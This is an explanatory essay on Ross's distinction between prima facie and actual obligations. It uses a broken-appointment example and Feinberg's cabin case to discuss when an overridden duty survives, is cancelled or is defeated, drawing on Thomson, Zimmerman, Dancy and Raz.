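# Prima facie and actual obligations: when an overridden duty stays in force, when it is cancelled, and when it becomes binding again

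## What is the difference between a prima facie obligation and an actual one?

A prima facie obligation is a consideration that would settle what someone ought to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. An actual obligation is what that person ought to do given everything of moral importance in the situation. The philosopher W. D. Ross drew the distinction in 1930 to explain what happens when duties conflict. Ethicists still rely on it, and so do specialists in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies reasoning about what ought to be the case. Both groups need to know whether an obligation that yields to a stronger one stays in force or lapses, and whether it can bind again later. Ross mostly wrote "duty" where later authors write "obligation", but the two words are interchangeable here.

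In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose, then finds that by missing the appointment she could prevent a serious accident or help the victims of one. Ross thinks she would be justified in missing it, and expects his readers to agree. He wants to explain correctly why. On his account, one consideration favours keeping promises and another favours relieving distress, and in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty".

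Ross calls an act a prima facie duty when, because it is an act of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, it would be a "duty proper" if it were not also an act of some other morally significant kind. Whether it is a duty proper, or actual duty, depends on all the morally significant kinds to which it belongs. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend, but going would mean abandoning injured people. She would have to go if keeping the promise were all that mattered morally. Because going would also abandon the injured, it remains her prima facie duty but is not her actual duty.

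A prima facie duty therefore rests on one feature of an act, and an actual duty on all of them. Ross calls being a prima facie duty a "parti-resultant" attribute and being an actual duty a "toti-resultant" one. He admits in a footnote that he has slightly overstated the point, since many facts about any act, such as the colour of the promiser's coat, make no difference to whether it is right. But he adds that one may not dismiss such a fact without considering it.

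Ross compares prima facie obligations to forces in mechanics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, even when other forces send it elsewhere, and its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Similarly, missing an appointment in order to help someone in distress tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Ross notes that the comparison is limited, because gravity acts on a body as a cause, whereas a lie's untruth does not cause its prima facie wrongness. That relation is closer to the one between the properties of a geometrical figure.

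### From several duties to one verdict

According to Ross, an agent's actual duty is the act, among all those open to them, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) applies this rule to the accident. Meeting the friend is prima facie right because it keeps a promise, and prima facie wrong because it fails to do the most good possible. Helping the victims is prima facie right because it benefits them, and prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise. The promiser weighs the rightness of each act against its wrongness and finds that helping has the greater balance of rightness.

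Because the rule compares the available acts, it gives an answer even when every option is bad. The least bad act is then the actual duty, and the person who does it does nothing wrong on the whole. Ross thus avoids a problem for anyone who believes in several exceptionless duties, since two such duties can conflict and leave the agent with no permissible act.

The word "balance" suggests arithmetic, but Ross offers none. He holds that no general rules exist for comparing the stringency of prima facie duties, and he falls back on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. What he does give is a list of the duties and some indication of their usual weight. The list has seven entries at first:

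- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and also not lying, since anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes to be truthful
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude, the returning of services
- justice, in the narrow sense of matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, not injuring others

A few pages later, Ross combines justice, beneficence and self-improvement into a single duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five duties. He does not claim that the list is complete or final.

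Ross thinks the duty not to injure people normally outweighs the duty to benefit them, so that it is generally unjustifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. Duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude also normally outweigh beneficence. In the accident case, however, beneficence outweighs promise-keeping because the good at stake is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial.

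Critics have found Ross's account too loose. John Rawls complained in 1971 that a plurality of principles with no reasonable criteria for weighing them is only "half a conception". Ross had argued that his main opponents, the utilitarians who recognise several kinds of good, also have only opinion to go on when they decide whether a quantity of knowledge is worth more than a quantity of pleasure. This shows that Ross is no worse off than those utilitarians, but it does not answer Rawls's complaint, because Rawls wanted an ordering of principles and proposed one.

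### What can be known and what can only be judged

Ross is modest about our ability to weigh prima facie duties against each other, but very confident about what those duties are. He thinks it is self-evident, like a mathematical axiom, that keeping a promise is prima facie right. By this he means that a mature person who considers it properly needs no proof, not that infants know it or that it is obvious at first hearing. People learn it through particular cases, seeing that keeping this promise is prima facie right, then that keeping that one is, and eventually that keeping any promise is, much as a child learns from pairs of matches that two and two make four.

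Ross holds that we can never know what our actual duty is and can at most form a "considered opinion" about it. For him, a statement counts as knowledge only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises, and "she ought to help the victims" meets neither condition. It is not self-evident, because the act has features that count for and against it, and because nobody can trace its effects on many people over time. It does not follow from the general principles, because none of them tells us how to add up an act's merits and defects. Ross compares the verdict to a judgement that a poem is beautiful on the whole, which nobody deduces from a tally of its good and bad lines.

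Skelton (2024) notes in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that some philosophers doubt this last claim, and the accident case gives some reason to doubt it. If the appointment is trivial and people are bleeding in the road, it seems odd to say that the promiser merely has an opinion that she should stop. Ross could answer that the consequences are still unknown, but that would make every practical judgement equally uncertain, not just those about conflicts of duty.

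An opinion about one's actual duty can be mistaken only if there is a fact about what that duty is. In 1930 Ross took actual duty to depend on how things really are, not on the agent's evidence. On this view, someone who did one act in good faith and later learned that another would have been right should say that the other was right, though nobody may blame her for what she did. Ross repudiated this objective view in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), as Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. The change affects whether an actual duty depends on the agent's real circumstances, but either view allows the contrast between a prima facie duty, which rests on one feature of an act, and an actual duty, which rests on all of them.

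### Claims, appearances and the phrase "pro tanto"

Ross apologised for the expression "prima facie duty" right after introducing it, because he expected two misunderstandings. "Prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", which suggests a duty that only seems to exist and may vanish on inspection, but he meant an objective fact about the situation. Suppose the promiser believes she agreed to meet her friend today, then checks her messages and finds that she never did. Her duty was merely apparent, and nothing ever counted in favour of her going. If she really did promise and then comes across the accident, further reflection will not show that the promise was an illusion.

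The other misunderstanding is to think that prima facie duties are a kind of duty, alongside actual duties. Ross says that, strictly, a prima facie duty is not a duty but something "related in a special way to duty", and that it needs a separate noun. Similarly, a candidate for an office is not a kind of office-holder, though every elected office-holder was a candidate. If the promise to the friend were already a duty in the full sense, the promiser would fail in her duty by stopping for the injured, which is the conclusion Ross wants to avoid.

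The best available noun, "claim", came from Ross's Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard. In lectures of the 1920s, which Skelton quotes, Prichard proposed that what people call a conflict of duties is really a conflict of claims on us. These claims arise from different circumstances and differ in degree, and our duty is the act with the greatest claim on us. This proposal already contains most of Ross's structure, including the idea that the conflicting items come in degrees while the resulting duty conflicts with nothing. Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, judges the two men's views close and adds that Prichard, like Ross, recognised no rules for deciding conflicts.

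Ross liked the word "claim" because it is familiar and because it is natural to say that both the friend and the victims have a claim on the promiser. He rejected it partly because it describes the matter from the side of the person who is owed something, and ordinary language has no matching word for the side of the person who owes it. It also implies two people, whereas Ross thought that each of us has a duty to improve our own character, and it would be odd to say that our character has a claim on us.

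Many philosophers now say "pro tanto", Latin for "to that extent", where Ross said "prima facie". The American philosopher Shelly Kagan's reason, quoted in the encyclopedia article *W. D. Ross*, was that a prima facie reason appears to be a reason but may turn out not to be one. Ross had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by apologizing for the phrase. Eriksson (1991) explains that a pro tanto reason in Kagan's sense is always in force. The two phrases mean the same thing if "prima facie" is read as Ross asked.

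A deeper worry is how the two notions are related. In 1930 Ross defined a prima facie duty as what would be an actual duty if nothing else mattered. By 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have reversed the order of explanation. Following C. D. Broad, he began with the idea of an act's fitting one aspect of a situation and used it to explain actual duty. *More Right than Wrong* argues that he never made sense of the relation, and recommends giving up any separate notion of actual duty. On this proposal, which builds on Prichard, there is only what we have more or less duty to do, and what we have most duty to do. This would simplify the theory considerably without changing the description of the accident case, in which the promise counts for something and the victims' need counts for more.

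### Why neither Kant nor Moore fits the promise

Ross rejects two simpler theories, one of which is Immanuel Kant's. As Ross presents him, Kant held that duties of "perfect obligation", such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, may never be broken for the sake of duties of "imperfect obligation", such as relieving distress. On that view, someone must not stop to help at an accident if stopping would break a promise. Ross thinks hardly anyone believes this on reflection, and that Kant mistakenly treats a consideration that always counts as one that is always decisive.

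G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, by contrast, recognised a single duty, to produce as much good as possible, and settled every apparent conflict by asking which act produces more. Ross calls this "ideal utilitarianism" because its list of goods extends beyond pleasure. He accepts its answer in the accident case, so he has to show that it reaches that answer for the wrong reason. He observes that someone who keeps a promise usually thinks about having made it, and hardly at all about total consequences.

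Ross also looks for cases where the verdicts differ. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, and that all other consequences are equal. Moore's principle requires the agent to break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thinks only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. He thinks the same if the other act would benefit A instead of B, because the promise was to do A that particular service.

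Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal. Keeping promises strengthens general confidence and breaking them weakens it, so keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x units in total, breaking it produces 1,001 − y, and keeping it is better. Ross answers by supposing that the rival act directly produces 1,000 + x + y + z units. Even after y is subtracted for the damage to confidence, its total exceeds that of keeping the promise by z, so the utilitarian must say that the promise should be broken, however small z is. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping or breaking it will not affect anyone's confidence, but Ross does not believe that this removes the duty.

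The argument is strong against anyone who values promises only for their effects. Later ideal utilitarians, among them A. C. Ewing and Oliver Johnson, avoided it by counting the keeping of a promise as good in itself, or the breaking of one as bad in itself. They can then match Ross's verdicts, because breaking the promise counts as a loss in the total. But they too now treat the promise as weighing against helping the victims even when helping is right, and the remaining dispute is over whether its weight is a kind of value. On what becomes of an outweighed promise, the important contrast is with two simpler views. Kant holds that a promise can never be outweighed, and on Moore's original principle a promise gives no reason of its own to keep it when keeping it would produce less good.

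### Overridden, cancelled, violated

Ross holds that the promiser who stops to help the victims still recognises a prima facie duty to her friend throughout, will feel some compunction, and owes the friend some amends. Her promise is **overridden**, meaning that she ought not to act on it because a stronger obligation conflicts with it, but it remains in force as a prima facie obligation.

If there is no accident, but the friend calls in the morning and releases her, the promise is **cancelled**. It has no force left, so she wrongs nobody and owes nothing if she stays at home. Release is the plainest of several ways this can happen.

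Finally, suppose there is no accident or telephone call, and she stays at home because she cannot be bothered to go out. The promise is **violated**, meaning that it is in force and she does not fulfil it. In *Reasoning about Obligations*, a study in deontic logic, van der Torre (1997) writes that a violated obligation is not cancelled and only stops being a cue for action. Once the hour has passed, there is no point in setting out, but she has still let her friend down.

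An overridden obligation is easily confused with a violated one, because both go unfulfilled. In *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan discuss someone who saves a drowning child and so misses a birthday party she promised to attend. They say that she violates her prima facie obligation. She does, but she violates no actual obligation, and on Ross's account only that would make her act wrong on the whole. The literature also uses "cancelled" inconsistently. In van der Torre and Tan's earlier paper, *Cancelling and overshadowing* (1995), the word describes what one obligation does to another by overriding it. In Ross's case the overriding obligation leaves the promise in force, so "overridden" and "cancelled" need to be kept separate.

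Eighteenth-century moralists did not separate overriding an obligation from cancelling it. Richard Price, whose theory resembles Ross's in many ways, wrote that a great public benefit may "suspend" or "set aside" a competing obligation, and elsewhere that such a benefit cancels the obligation. Skelton takes this as a reason to doubt that Price had the notion of a prima facie duty, since Ross's duties remain in force when they are overridden.

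### Conditional obligations and strengthening the condition

To state such differences exactly, logicians write O(a|b) for "if b is the case, a ought to be the case". An unconditional obligation is O(a|T), where T is any statement that is bound to be true. Ross sometimes called a prima facie duty a "conditional duty", but in this notation the condition is just b, and the obligation may be either prima facie or actual.

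The most important inference for what follows is **strengthening the condition**, which logicians call strengthening of the antecedent. It is the step from O(a|b) to O(a|b and c). Whatever one ought to do if b holds, one ought also to do if b and c both hold. Let m mean that the promiser meets her friend, and r that it is raining. If we take her promise as given, O(m|T) holds, and strengthening yields O(m|r). She ought to meet her friend in the rain too, and nobody would object to that conclusion.

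Let c mean instead that there has been an accident, and h that she stays to help, which rules out meeting her friend. Then O(h|c) holds, and strengthening the condition in O(m|T) yields O(m|c), so given the accident she ought to help and she ought to meet her friend. This describes her position accurately if O stands for prima facie obligation, since both considerations bear on her. On Ross's view it is unacceptable if O stands for actual obligation, because she cannot do both.

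Logicians who want to define what finally binds therefore restrict the step. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, list several restricted versions. One allows strengthening only if a is still possible given the enlarged condition. This does not help with the accident, because the promiser could still leave the victims and keep her appointment. Another forbids strengthening an obligation when it conflicts with one that has a narrower condition. This blocks O(m|c), because "there has been an accident" is narrower than no condition at all. Ross reaches the same result by comparing how much the promise and the victims' need matter, which the breadth of a condition does not measure.

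Ross's own remarks indicate how far strengthening holds for prima facie duties. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area or the size of its third angle, and Ross says that keeping a promise is likewise prima facie right whatever other characteristics the act may have. Rain and road accidents are further characteristics of this sort, so O(m|c) stands. But once the friend has telephoned to release her, going to the meeting place no longer keeps a promise that binds her. The duty rested on that feature, so the inference from O(m|T) to "she ought to go even if he has released her" fails for both prima facie and actual obligation.

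## Does an obligation survive when it is right to break it?

Ross's evidence that the promise survives the accident is that we feel compunction for breaking it and owe amends. He discusses both in one sentence of *The Right and the Good*, describing the feeling as "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction".

Ross chose the feeling with some care. Shame and repentance would suit someone who had done wrong, and the promiser who stops for the injured has not. But feelings are weak evidence, because they can outlast their grounds, as when someone who has given up a religion still feels uneasy about breaking its rules. The duty to make amends is harder to explain away as a habit of mind. Put as an argument, Ross's remark comes to this:

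1. Someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress owes the promisee some amends, and has reason to feel compunction.
2. If the promise had lost all its force before she broke it, she would owe no amends and have no reason for compunction.
3. So the promise still had force when she broke it.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise. The claim that she owes amends rests on what people think when they reflect. Ross treated such convictions as the data of ethics, much as perceptions are the data of natural science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would discard one only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. The claim that a promise no longer in force leaves no duty to make amends is easier to challenge, since that duty might have some other source. The word "force" is also vague, since it could mean an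 obligation or something weaker.

Skelton uses the duty to make amends to distinguish Ross from Richard Price, whose verbs for what happens to an outweighed duty ("suspend", "set aside", "cancel") do not all mean the same thing. If the accident cancelled the promise, the friend would have no more to complain about than if he had released the promisor from it. If the accident only suspended the promise, she might still have to set off once the victims were safe, but she would owe him nothing for the hour he had already spent waiting. Only a promise that stays in force throughout explains why she owes him something for that hour. Price's view is unclear, however. In one passage he says that the greater good suspends the "influence" of rival duties, and a duty could lose its influence on a decision without lapsing. Skelton's better evidence is that Price does not clearly say anything like Ross's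 remark about amends.

### An obligation, a claim or a reason

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1978 that the term "prima facie" was a mistake. In his view, it does not pick out a special kind of obligation or something less than one. The promiser simply has an obligation to her friend, and what she ought to do all things considered is a separate question. This avoids a difficulty for Ross, who has to say that she owes her friend amends because of something that was, strictly speaking, never a duty. Ross and Searle still agree that whatever bound her before the accident binds her during it.

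Judith Jarvis Thomson also separates having an obligation from what one ought to do. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she imagines that she has promised a banana to C and another to D, and can then find only one. She thinks it trivially true that she has an obligation to each of them, but she denies that she both ought to give C a banana and ought to give D a banana. Someone who asked for advice in this situation would get no help from being told that they ought to do each.

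The British philosopher Bernard Williams and the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus had defended the claim that Thomson denies. If she rightly gives the banana to C, it may still be appropriate for her to feel remorse or guilt about D, and to compensate him for any loss. Philosophers call these responses "moral remainders" or "moral residue". The argument is that they would not be appropriate unless it was also true that she ought to have given D a banana.

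Ross infers from compunction that the losing promise still counted. The argument from Williams and Marcus uses remorse and guilt to support a much stronger conclusion, that she still actually ought to have kept it. On that view, she could not avoid failing to do something she ought to have done, which is the result Ross designed his distinction to prevent. But remorse and guilt are close to the shame and repentance that Ross says we do not feel. If compunction is the fitting response, the stronger conclusion loses much of its support.

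Thomson traces the argument to an assumption she calls the Simplifying Idea, which is that a moral consideration can matter only by entailing that somebody ought to do something. If we drop this assumption, the broken promise can explain the residue by itself. On her account, a promise gives the promisee a claim, which constrains the promiser's behaviour. Part of that constraint is that the promiser may have to make amends if she does not honour the claim. D is owed something because his claim was not met, even though it was right not to meet it.

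On a more modest view, only a pro tanto reason, in Kagan's sense, survives. Ross himself sometimes wrote this way, saying that a promise "constitutes a reason why it should be fulfilled". But people can often act against such a reason without owing anyone anything afterwards. Someone with fifty pounds to give away may have good reason to send it to either of two charities. If she picks one, she owes the other nothing, although her reason for giving to the other is as good as it was. The promiser's case seems different because the promiser owed her presence to one particular person.

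If that is right, Ross's evidence supports only part of his theory. It supports the claim that promises and other duties owed to particular people remain in force when outweighed, but it offers little support for the same claim about beneficence. Someone who keeps a solemn promise instead of doing some general good does not owe amends to everyone who might have benefited. Her duty of beneficence may still have been in force, but the argument for that cannot rely on amends.

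### Promises with unstated exceptions

Some philosophers think that nothing survives, because there was never a duty that covered the case. On this view, "I'll meet you at noon" is short for roughly "I'll meet you at noon unless I come across people who badly need my help", so a promiser who stops to help such people does not break her promise. The position is called specificationism, and most of the debate about it concerns rights, which correspond to duties owed to the right-holder. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, distinguishes a version in which the exception is part of the right's content from one in which the right exists only when the exceptional circumstances are absent.

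Thomson examined two ways of building an exception into a promise to give D a banana. If the exception is part of what is promised, D receives a claim that the promisor give him a banana if and only if she ought to. If she ought instead to give the banana to a third person who is starving, she fully honours D's claim by giving him nothing. If the exception determines whether D has a claim at all, then in the same case he never had one. Either way, she has nothing to make up to D.

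Thomson thinks that both versions get the order of explanation backwards. We work out what we ought to do partly by asking what claims people have on us, so whether a claim exists cannot depend on what we ought to do. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, replies that the exceptions might be few and general, such as one for emergencies. We could then state the right with its exceptions, add the facts and derive the verdict, which is how moral principles ordinarily explain things. A surprising case may force us to redraft the exceptions, but every moral theorist revises principles in light of cases. He adds that deciding where a right stops involves the same weighing as deciding when a prima facie right is overridden.

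This is a fair defence, but if everyone does the same weighing and reaches the same verdicts, specificationists cannot claim an advantage on either point, and the dispute has to be about what the losing party is owed afterwards.

### The hiker in the cabin

The standard test case comes from Joel Feinberg's lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A backpacker is caught in an unexpected blizzard in the high mountains and finds a cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks she may do all this but must pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

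Feinberg describes the case with a distinction he borrows from Thomson. To **infringe** a right is to act against it, and to **violate** it is to infringe it wrongly. (The deontic logicians use "violate" more broadly.) The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg argues that the right must have survived the blizzard, since she owes the owner compensation for the same reason that one must repay a debt. If the owner had no right against her, sympathy or charity might be appropriate, but she would not owe him compensation.

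Feinberg does not think every justified harm works like this. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence owes the attacker's heirs nothing, and Feinberg suggests that the attacker's right to life did not extend that far. He contrasts this with Thomson's example of an aggressor who drives a tank with a child tied to the front at someone who has nowhere to hide. The victim destroys the tank and kills them both. He owes nothing for the aggressor's death, but he has a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents. Feinberg therefore takes a duty to make amends to show that a right was infringed, and thinks there may have been no right covering the case when no amends are due.

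Shafer-Landau presents the cabin case as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) the owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin; (2) so everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission; (3) so it is impermissible for them to use it without permission; (4) yet the hiker may do this. A follower of Ross denies that the third claim follows from the second, because a prima facie duty not to enter does not make entering impermissible. Shafer-Landau instead rejects the first claim. He thinks the owner's right is absolute but does not extend to emergencies like this one.

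Shafer-Landau then has to explain why the hiker owes anything. Phillip Montague, who favours prima facie rights, had raised this problem with another of Thomson's examples, in which someone breaks into a stranger's freezer to get a steak for a bystander who will die without protein. Montague argued that if the stranger's right never covered this, there is no basis for regret, compensation or even an explanation. Shafer-Landau answers that the specificationist sets the boundaries of the right by weighing many considerations, and that those which are outweighed do not disappear. They explain the remaining moral cost exactly as overridden prima facie rights would. But then something does survive, and it has the same role as Ross's prima facie duty. The two sides still disagree about whether to call it a right, but much less about the moral facts of the cabin case.

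### Other sources of compensation

A more serious objection to Ross is that the debt may come from something other than the right that was overridden. According to Spafford, the American philosopher Loren Lomasky points out that breaking into the cabin served only the hiker's ends, so the owner should not have to bear the costs. Spafford notes that such a principle is plausible even when nobody has infringed a right. Ross's own list of duties suggests a similar explanation, since it includes gratitude for accepted benefits, and the hiker has accepted a large one from the owner. On either account, the hiker could owe compensation without having breached any duty.

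The cabin is therefore a poor test, because the person who overrode the right also gained from doing so. The accident is a better test, because the injured gain a great deal when the promiser misses her appointment, and she gains nothing. If whoever benefited owed amends, the injured would owe the friend an apology, but the promiser owes it. Spafford raises the same difficulty for Lomasky's principle, since the person who infringes a right is often not the one who benefits.

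Perhaps the debt is a new duty that arises from the harm. Ross first says that duties of reparation rest on a "previous wrongful act", which would exclude a promise rightly broken, but a few pages later he says they arise from injuring others. On the second, wider description, the friend's wasted hour in the cold could create a new duty even if the promise was no longer in force. But a loss alone does not create a duty. If she had declined his invitation, he might have been just as disappointed, and she would owe him nothing. His loss matters because she had promised to be there, so the explanation still depends on the promise.

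Another proposal is that the blizzard replaces the owner's right with a different one. *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, attributes to Gaus the view that the owner keeps only a "liability-right", a right that the hiker not raid his cabin without paying. This explains why she owes him money. But it also implies that a hiker who pays in full has respected the owner's right completely, like a guest who settles a hotel bill, and so has nothing to regret. Feinberg thinks it would be appropriate for her to express some regret for the damage, and this seems right. The post agrees with Ross about amends: if the circumstances had annulled the owner's right, the hiker would not wrong him by entering and would owe him nothing.

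The legal philosopher John Gardner offered an explanation he called the continuity thesis, that the reason for a duty remains after the duty ends. Spafford illustrates it with a bus fare. Passengers ought to pay because their fares help to keep the buses running. Someone who forgets can no longer pay before riding, so that duty is gone, but the reason for it remains and now requires her to post a cheque. Applied to the accident, the thesis means that once the hour has passed she no longer has a duty to be there, but the reason for that duty now requires the next best thing, such as an explanation and another meeting.

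Spafford objects that every other passenger has the same reason to keep the buses running, so the thesis cannot explain why the person who forgot should be the one to post the cheque. Replying that her failure gives her a special reason would assume the conclusion. The objection works for buses, where the passengers share the reason. It is weaker against promises, because the promise singled out the promiser before anything went wrong. If Gardner is right, though, the amends show only that the reason behind the obligation outlasted the appointment, not that the obligation itself was in force while she was bandaging people.

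Spafford argues against the thesis that anyone who imposes a cost on another person by infringing their right has a special duty to compensate them. In one of his cases, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends someone an email in which the owner of the account appears to consent to something. The recipient acts on it in good faith, and the owner suffers a serious loss. The recipient has wronged the owner, who never consented, but Spafford thinks it unfair to make a blameless person bear the whole cost, and thinks the two should share it. If Spafford is right, the hiker, who is also blameless, may owe the cabin's owner less than Feinberg supposed.

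Ross infers a surviving obligation from a debt. Spafford denies only the converse, that infringing a right always creates a debt of compensation, so his argument does not undermine Ross's. If Spafford is right, we could no longer treat missing compensation as a sign that there was no right. He also thinks that a blameless wrongdoer still has a duty to apologise, and an apology may be enough for Ross, who asks only that the promiser make it up to her friend "somehow". An apology may even be better evidence of a surviving obligation than a payment, because people pay money for many reasons, while an apology makes sense only if the other person was entitled to something he did not get.

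### Prima facie obligation and doing the best one can

The arguments so far start from what follows a broken promise and infer what was in force when it was broken. One can also ask what a prima facie obligation is and whether it could lapse in a conflict. Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, does this for the view that one ought always to do the best one can. Zimmerman allows the ranking of options to give special weight to an agent's keeping her own promises, so the best option need not be the one with the best consequences, and even Ross's theory can take this form.

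Many philosophers thought such a view could not accommodate prima facie obligations, and Fred Feldman, one of its leading defenders, called the concept a "mirage". The problem arises if we treat the duty to keep promises as a conditional obligation: if you have promised, you ought to do as you promised. Logicians accept a rule called necessity detachment, by which a conditional obligation becomes unconditional once the agent can no longer avoid its condition. Someone who has promised can no longer change the fact that she promised. It would follow that she actually ought to meet her friend, whatever has happened on the road.

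Zimmerman answers by defining actual and prima facie obligations separately. Someone actually ought to do an act if she can do it, she can refrain from it, and every way of refraining is worse than some way of doing it. She has a prima facie obligation to do it if doing it is better than not doing it, all else being equal. This means that each course of events open to her in which she does the act is better than the closest one in which she does not.

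Zimmerman illustrates this with a conflict between reparation and beneficence, but the accident works equally well. The promiser has three possibilities, from best to worst:

- she helps the victims and misses her friend
- she meets her friend and leaves the victims
- she does neither

She actually ought to help, because she helps in the best possibility. The possibility in which she does neither is worse than the one in which she meets her friend, and the two differ only in whether she meets him. So her promise still gives her a prima facie obligation to meet him, even though she ought not to. The obligation to help overrides it, in Zimmerman's sense, because every course in which she meets her friend is worse than some course in which she helps.

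Whether the obligation survives depends on which alternative is closest, and Zimmerman does not define closeness. If the closest alternative is what the promiser would do if she were not on her way to her friend, it is presumably helping the victims. That is better than meeting him, so the promise would fail the test. The obligation survives only if the closest alternative is the one that changes as little as possible.

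The analysis also leaves amends separate. It is better to meet the friend than neither to meet him nor to help, but this does not settle what she owes him after helping. Zimmerman can add a conditional obligation to make amends, which is how he treats Ross's duty of reparation. Someone who holds that we ought to do the best we can may therefore accept, without relying on compunction or compensation, that the promise survives.

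Zimmerman's analysis differs from Ross's in one kind of case. Suppose that going to meet her friend would itself cause a fatal crash, and that she can do nothing to prevent this. Every course of events in which she goes then contains the crash, and the closest one in which she stays at home does not, so on Zimmerman's definition she has no prima facie obligation to go. He responds by distinguishing two kinds of prima facie obligation. The obligation "in practice" depends on what the agent can bring about, and she does not have it here. The obligation "in principle" depends on a comparison of all possible courses of events, including those not open to her, and he introduces it to fit Ross's claim that the general duties hold necessarily. Yet she would surely owe her friend an explanation for staying at home, just as she does when she stops for the injured. If owing amends is a sign that an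 obligation survives, this is evidence that the obligation in principle does.

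## What cancels an obligation altogether?

The accident justifies the promiser in missing her friend. If he phones to release her, she no longer needs a justification, because the call ends the promise rather than giving her a competing reason that outweighs it. Several other events can also end a promise.

### Release, fulfilment, failed conditions and bad beginnings

Only the person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it. Injured people cannot release her from her appointment, however much they need her, and neither can a passer-by who thinks the appointment silly. The friend she promised to meet can release her for a bad reason or for none, but he must do so freely and with a fair idea of the facts. If she gets him to let her off by pretending to be ill, it is natural to think she is still bound.

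International lawyers treat consent between states in much the same way. In its commentary on the articles on state responsibility that it adopted in 2001, the International Law Commission (2007), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, notes that error, fraud, corruption or coercion may invalidate a state's consent to an otherwise unlawful act. It also distinguishes consent to one act from consent to end the obligation. A state that lets foreign aircraft cross its territory does not give up its general right to keep them out. Similarly, a friend who excuses the promiser from one of their weekly lunches has not ended the arrangement, and the promiser should still come the following week. The two kinds of consent have the same effect only when the promise concerns a single occasion, as in the accident case.

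Keeping a promise also ends the obligation. If a woman promises to meet a friend for lunch at noon and does so, she has no further duty to meet him. An accident can outweigh her promise at half past eleven but not at three, because by then she has kept it. An outweighed promise goes unfulfilled, so we still have to explain what happens to the duty.

A promise may also depend on a condition. Suppose she said, "I'll meet you at the museum if it's open", and the museum is closed. She has no duty to go, and she has not let him down, because she never promised to come if it was closed. The accident case differs because her promise there made no exception for accidents, or so Ross's followers maintain against the specificationists, who read such exceptions into promises generally.

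Finally, a promise may be defective from the start, as it would be if the "friend" had extracted it by threatening her, or by inventing an illness and begging for company. Strictly, such a promise is not cancelled, because it never had any force. In English law, by contrast, a contract made under duress or because of a fraudulent misstatement is usually voidable, which means that it stands until the victim chooses to set it aside. One could take a similar view of promises, on which the deceived promiser is bound until she uses something like the power of release that normally belongs to the promisee. On either view, if he threatened her, she owes him no explanation for staying at home.

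### Defeating a reason without outweighing it

The American philosopher John Pollock drew the best-known distinction of this kind about reasons for belief. Suppose an object looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a trustworthy person who has examined it tells you that it is blue, you have a reason to believe that it is not red, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the object, you have no reason to think that it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light. But its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red. Pollock calls the fact about the lamp an undercutting defeater.

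The accident is like the trustworthy witness, because it gives her a reason to do something that rules out meeting her friend. Release is like the lamp, because it removes her reason to go without giving her a reason to stay at home. The parallel helps explain the structure of the two cases, but it is less useful for explaining what remains afterwards. An outweighed promise still leaves her owing her friend something, whereas the fact that an object looked red requires nothing of you once you accept that it is blue. A theory of defeated beliefs therefore cannot by itself explain what is peculiar to overridden obligations.

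Jonathan Dancy brought a similar distinction into ethics in *Ethics without Principles* (2004). Dancy is a particularist, meaning he denies that sound moral judgement depends on having a suitable stock of moral principles. He separates considerations that favour an act from conditions that allow them to do so, which he calls enablers. The fact that she promised favours her going. The fact that nobody forced her to promise is an enabler. It isn't a second reason to go, since it would be strange to list "and I wasn't threatened" among her reasons for keeping the appointment. A threat is a disabler. Dancy adds that some conditions only strengthen or weaken a reason. If the friend says, "Come if you can, but don't worry about it", he has not released her, but a modest inconvenience would now be enough to justify staying away. A promise can therefore lose force by degrees, and it is cancelled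 when it has none left.

Dancy uses disablers to argue against Ross. If having promised to do something can count in favour of doing it on one occasion but not on another, then it seems false that it is always prima facie right to do what one has promised. Ross can reply that the duty is to keep promises that bind, and that a promise extorted by threat does not bind, just as a promise no longer binds after release. Dancy treats the absence of duress as separate from the reason to keep the promise, while Ross can treat it as part of that reason, but they reach the same verdict on the extorted promise.

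The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also distinguished reasons that stronger reasons override from reasons that some further fact cancels. Release is a cancelling condition in his sense. He then proposed another kind of defeat, which Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* illustrates with Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife to make decisions about their son's schooling only on the basis of the boy's interests. The cost of a private school and broader concerns about social justice would normally bear on the choice. Colin's promise is a reason for him not to act on these considerations, which Raz calls an exclusionary reason, but it neither outweighs nor cancels them.

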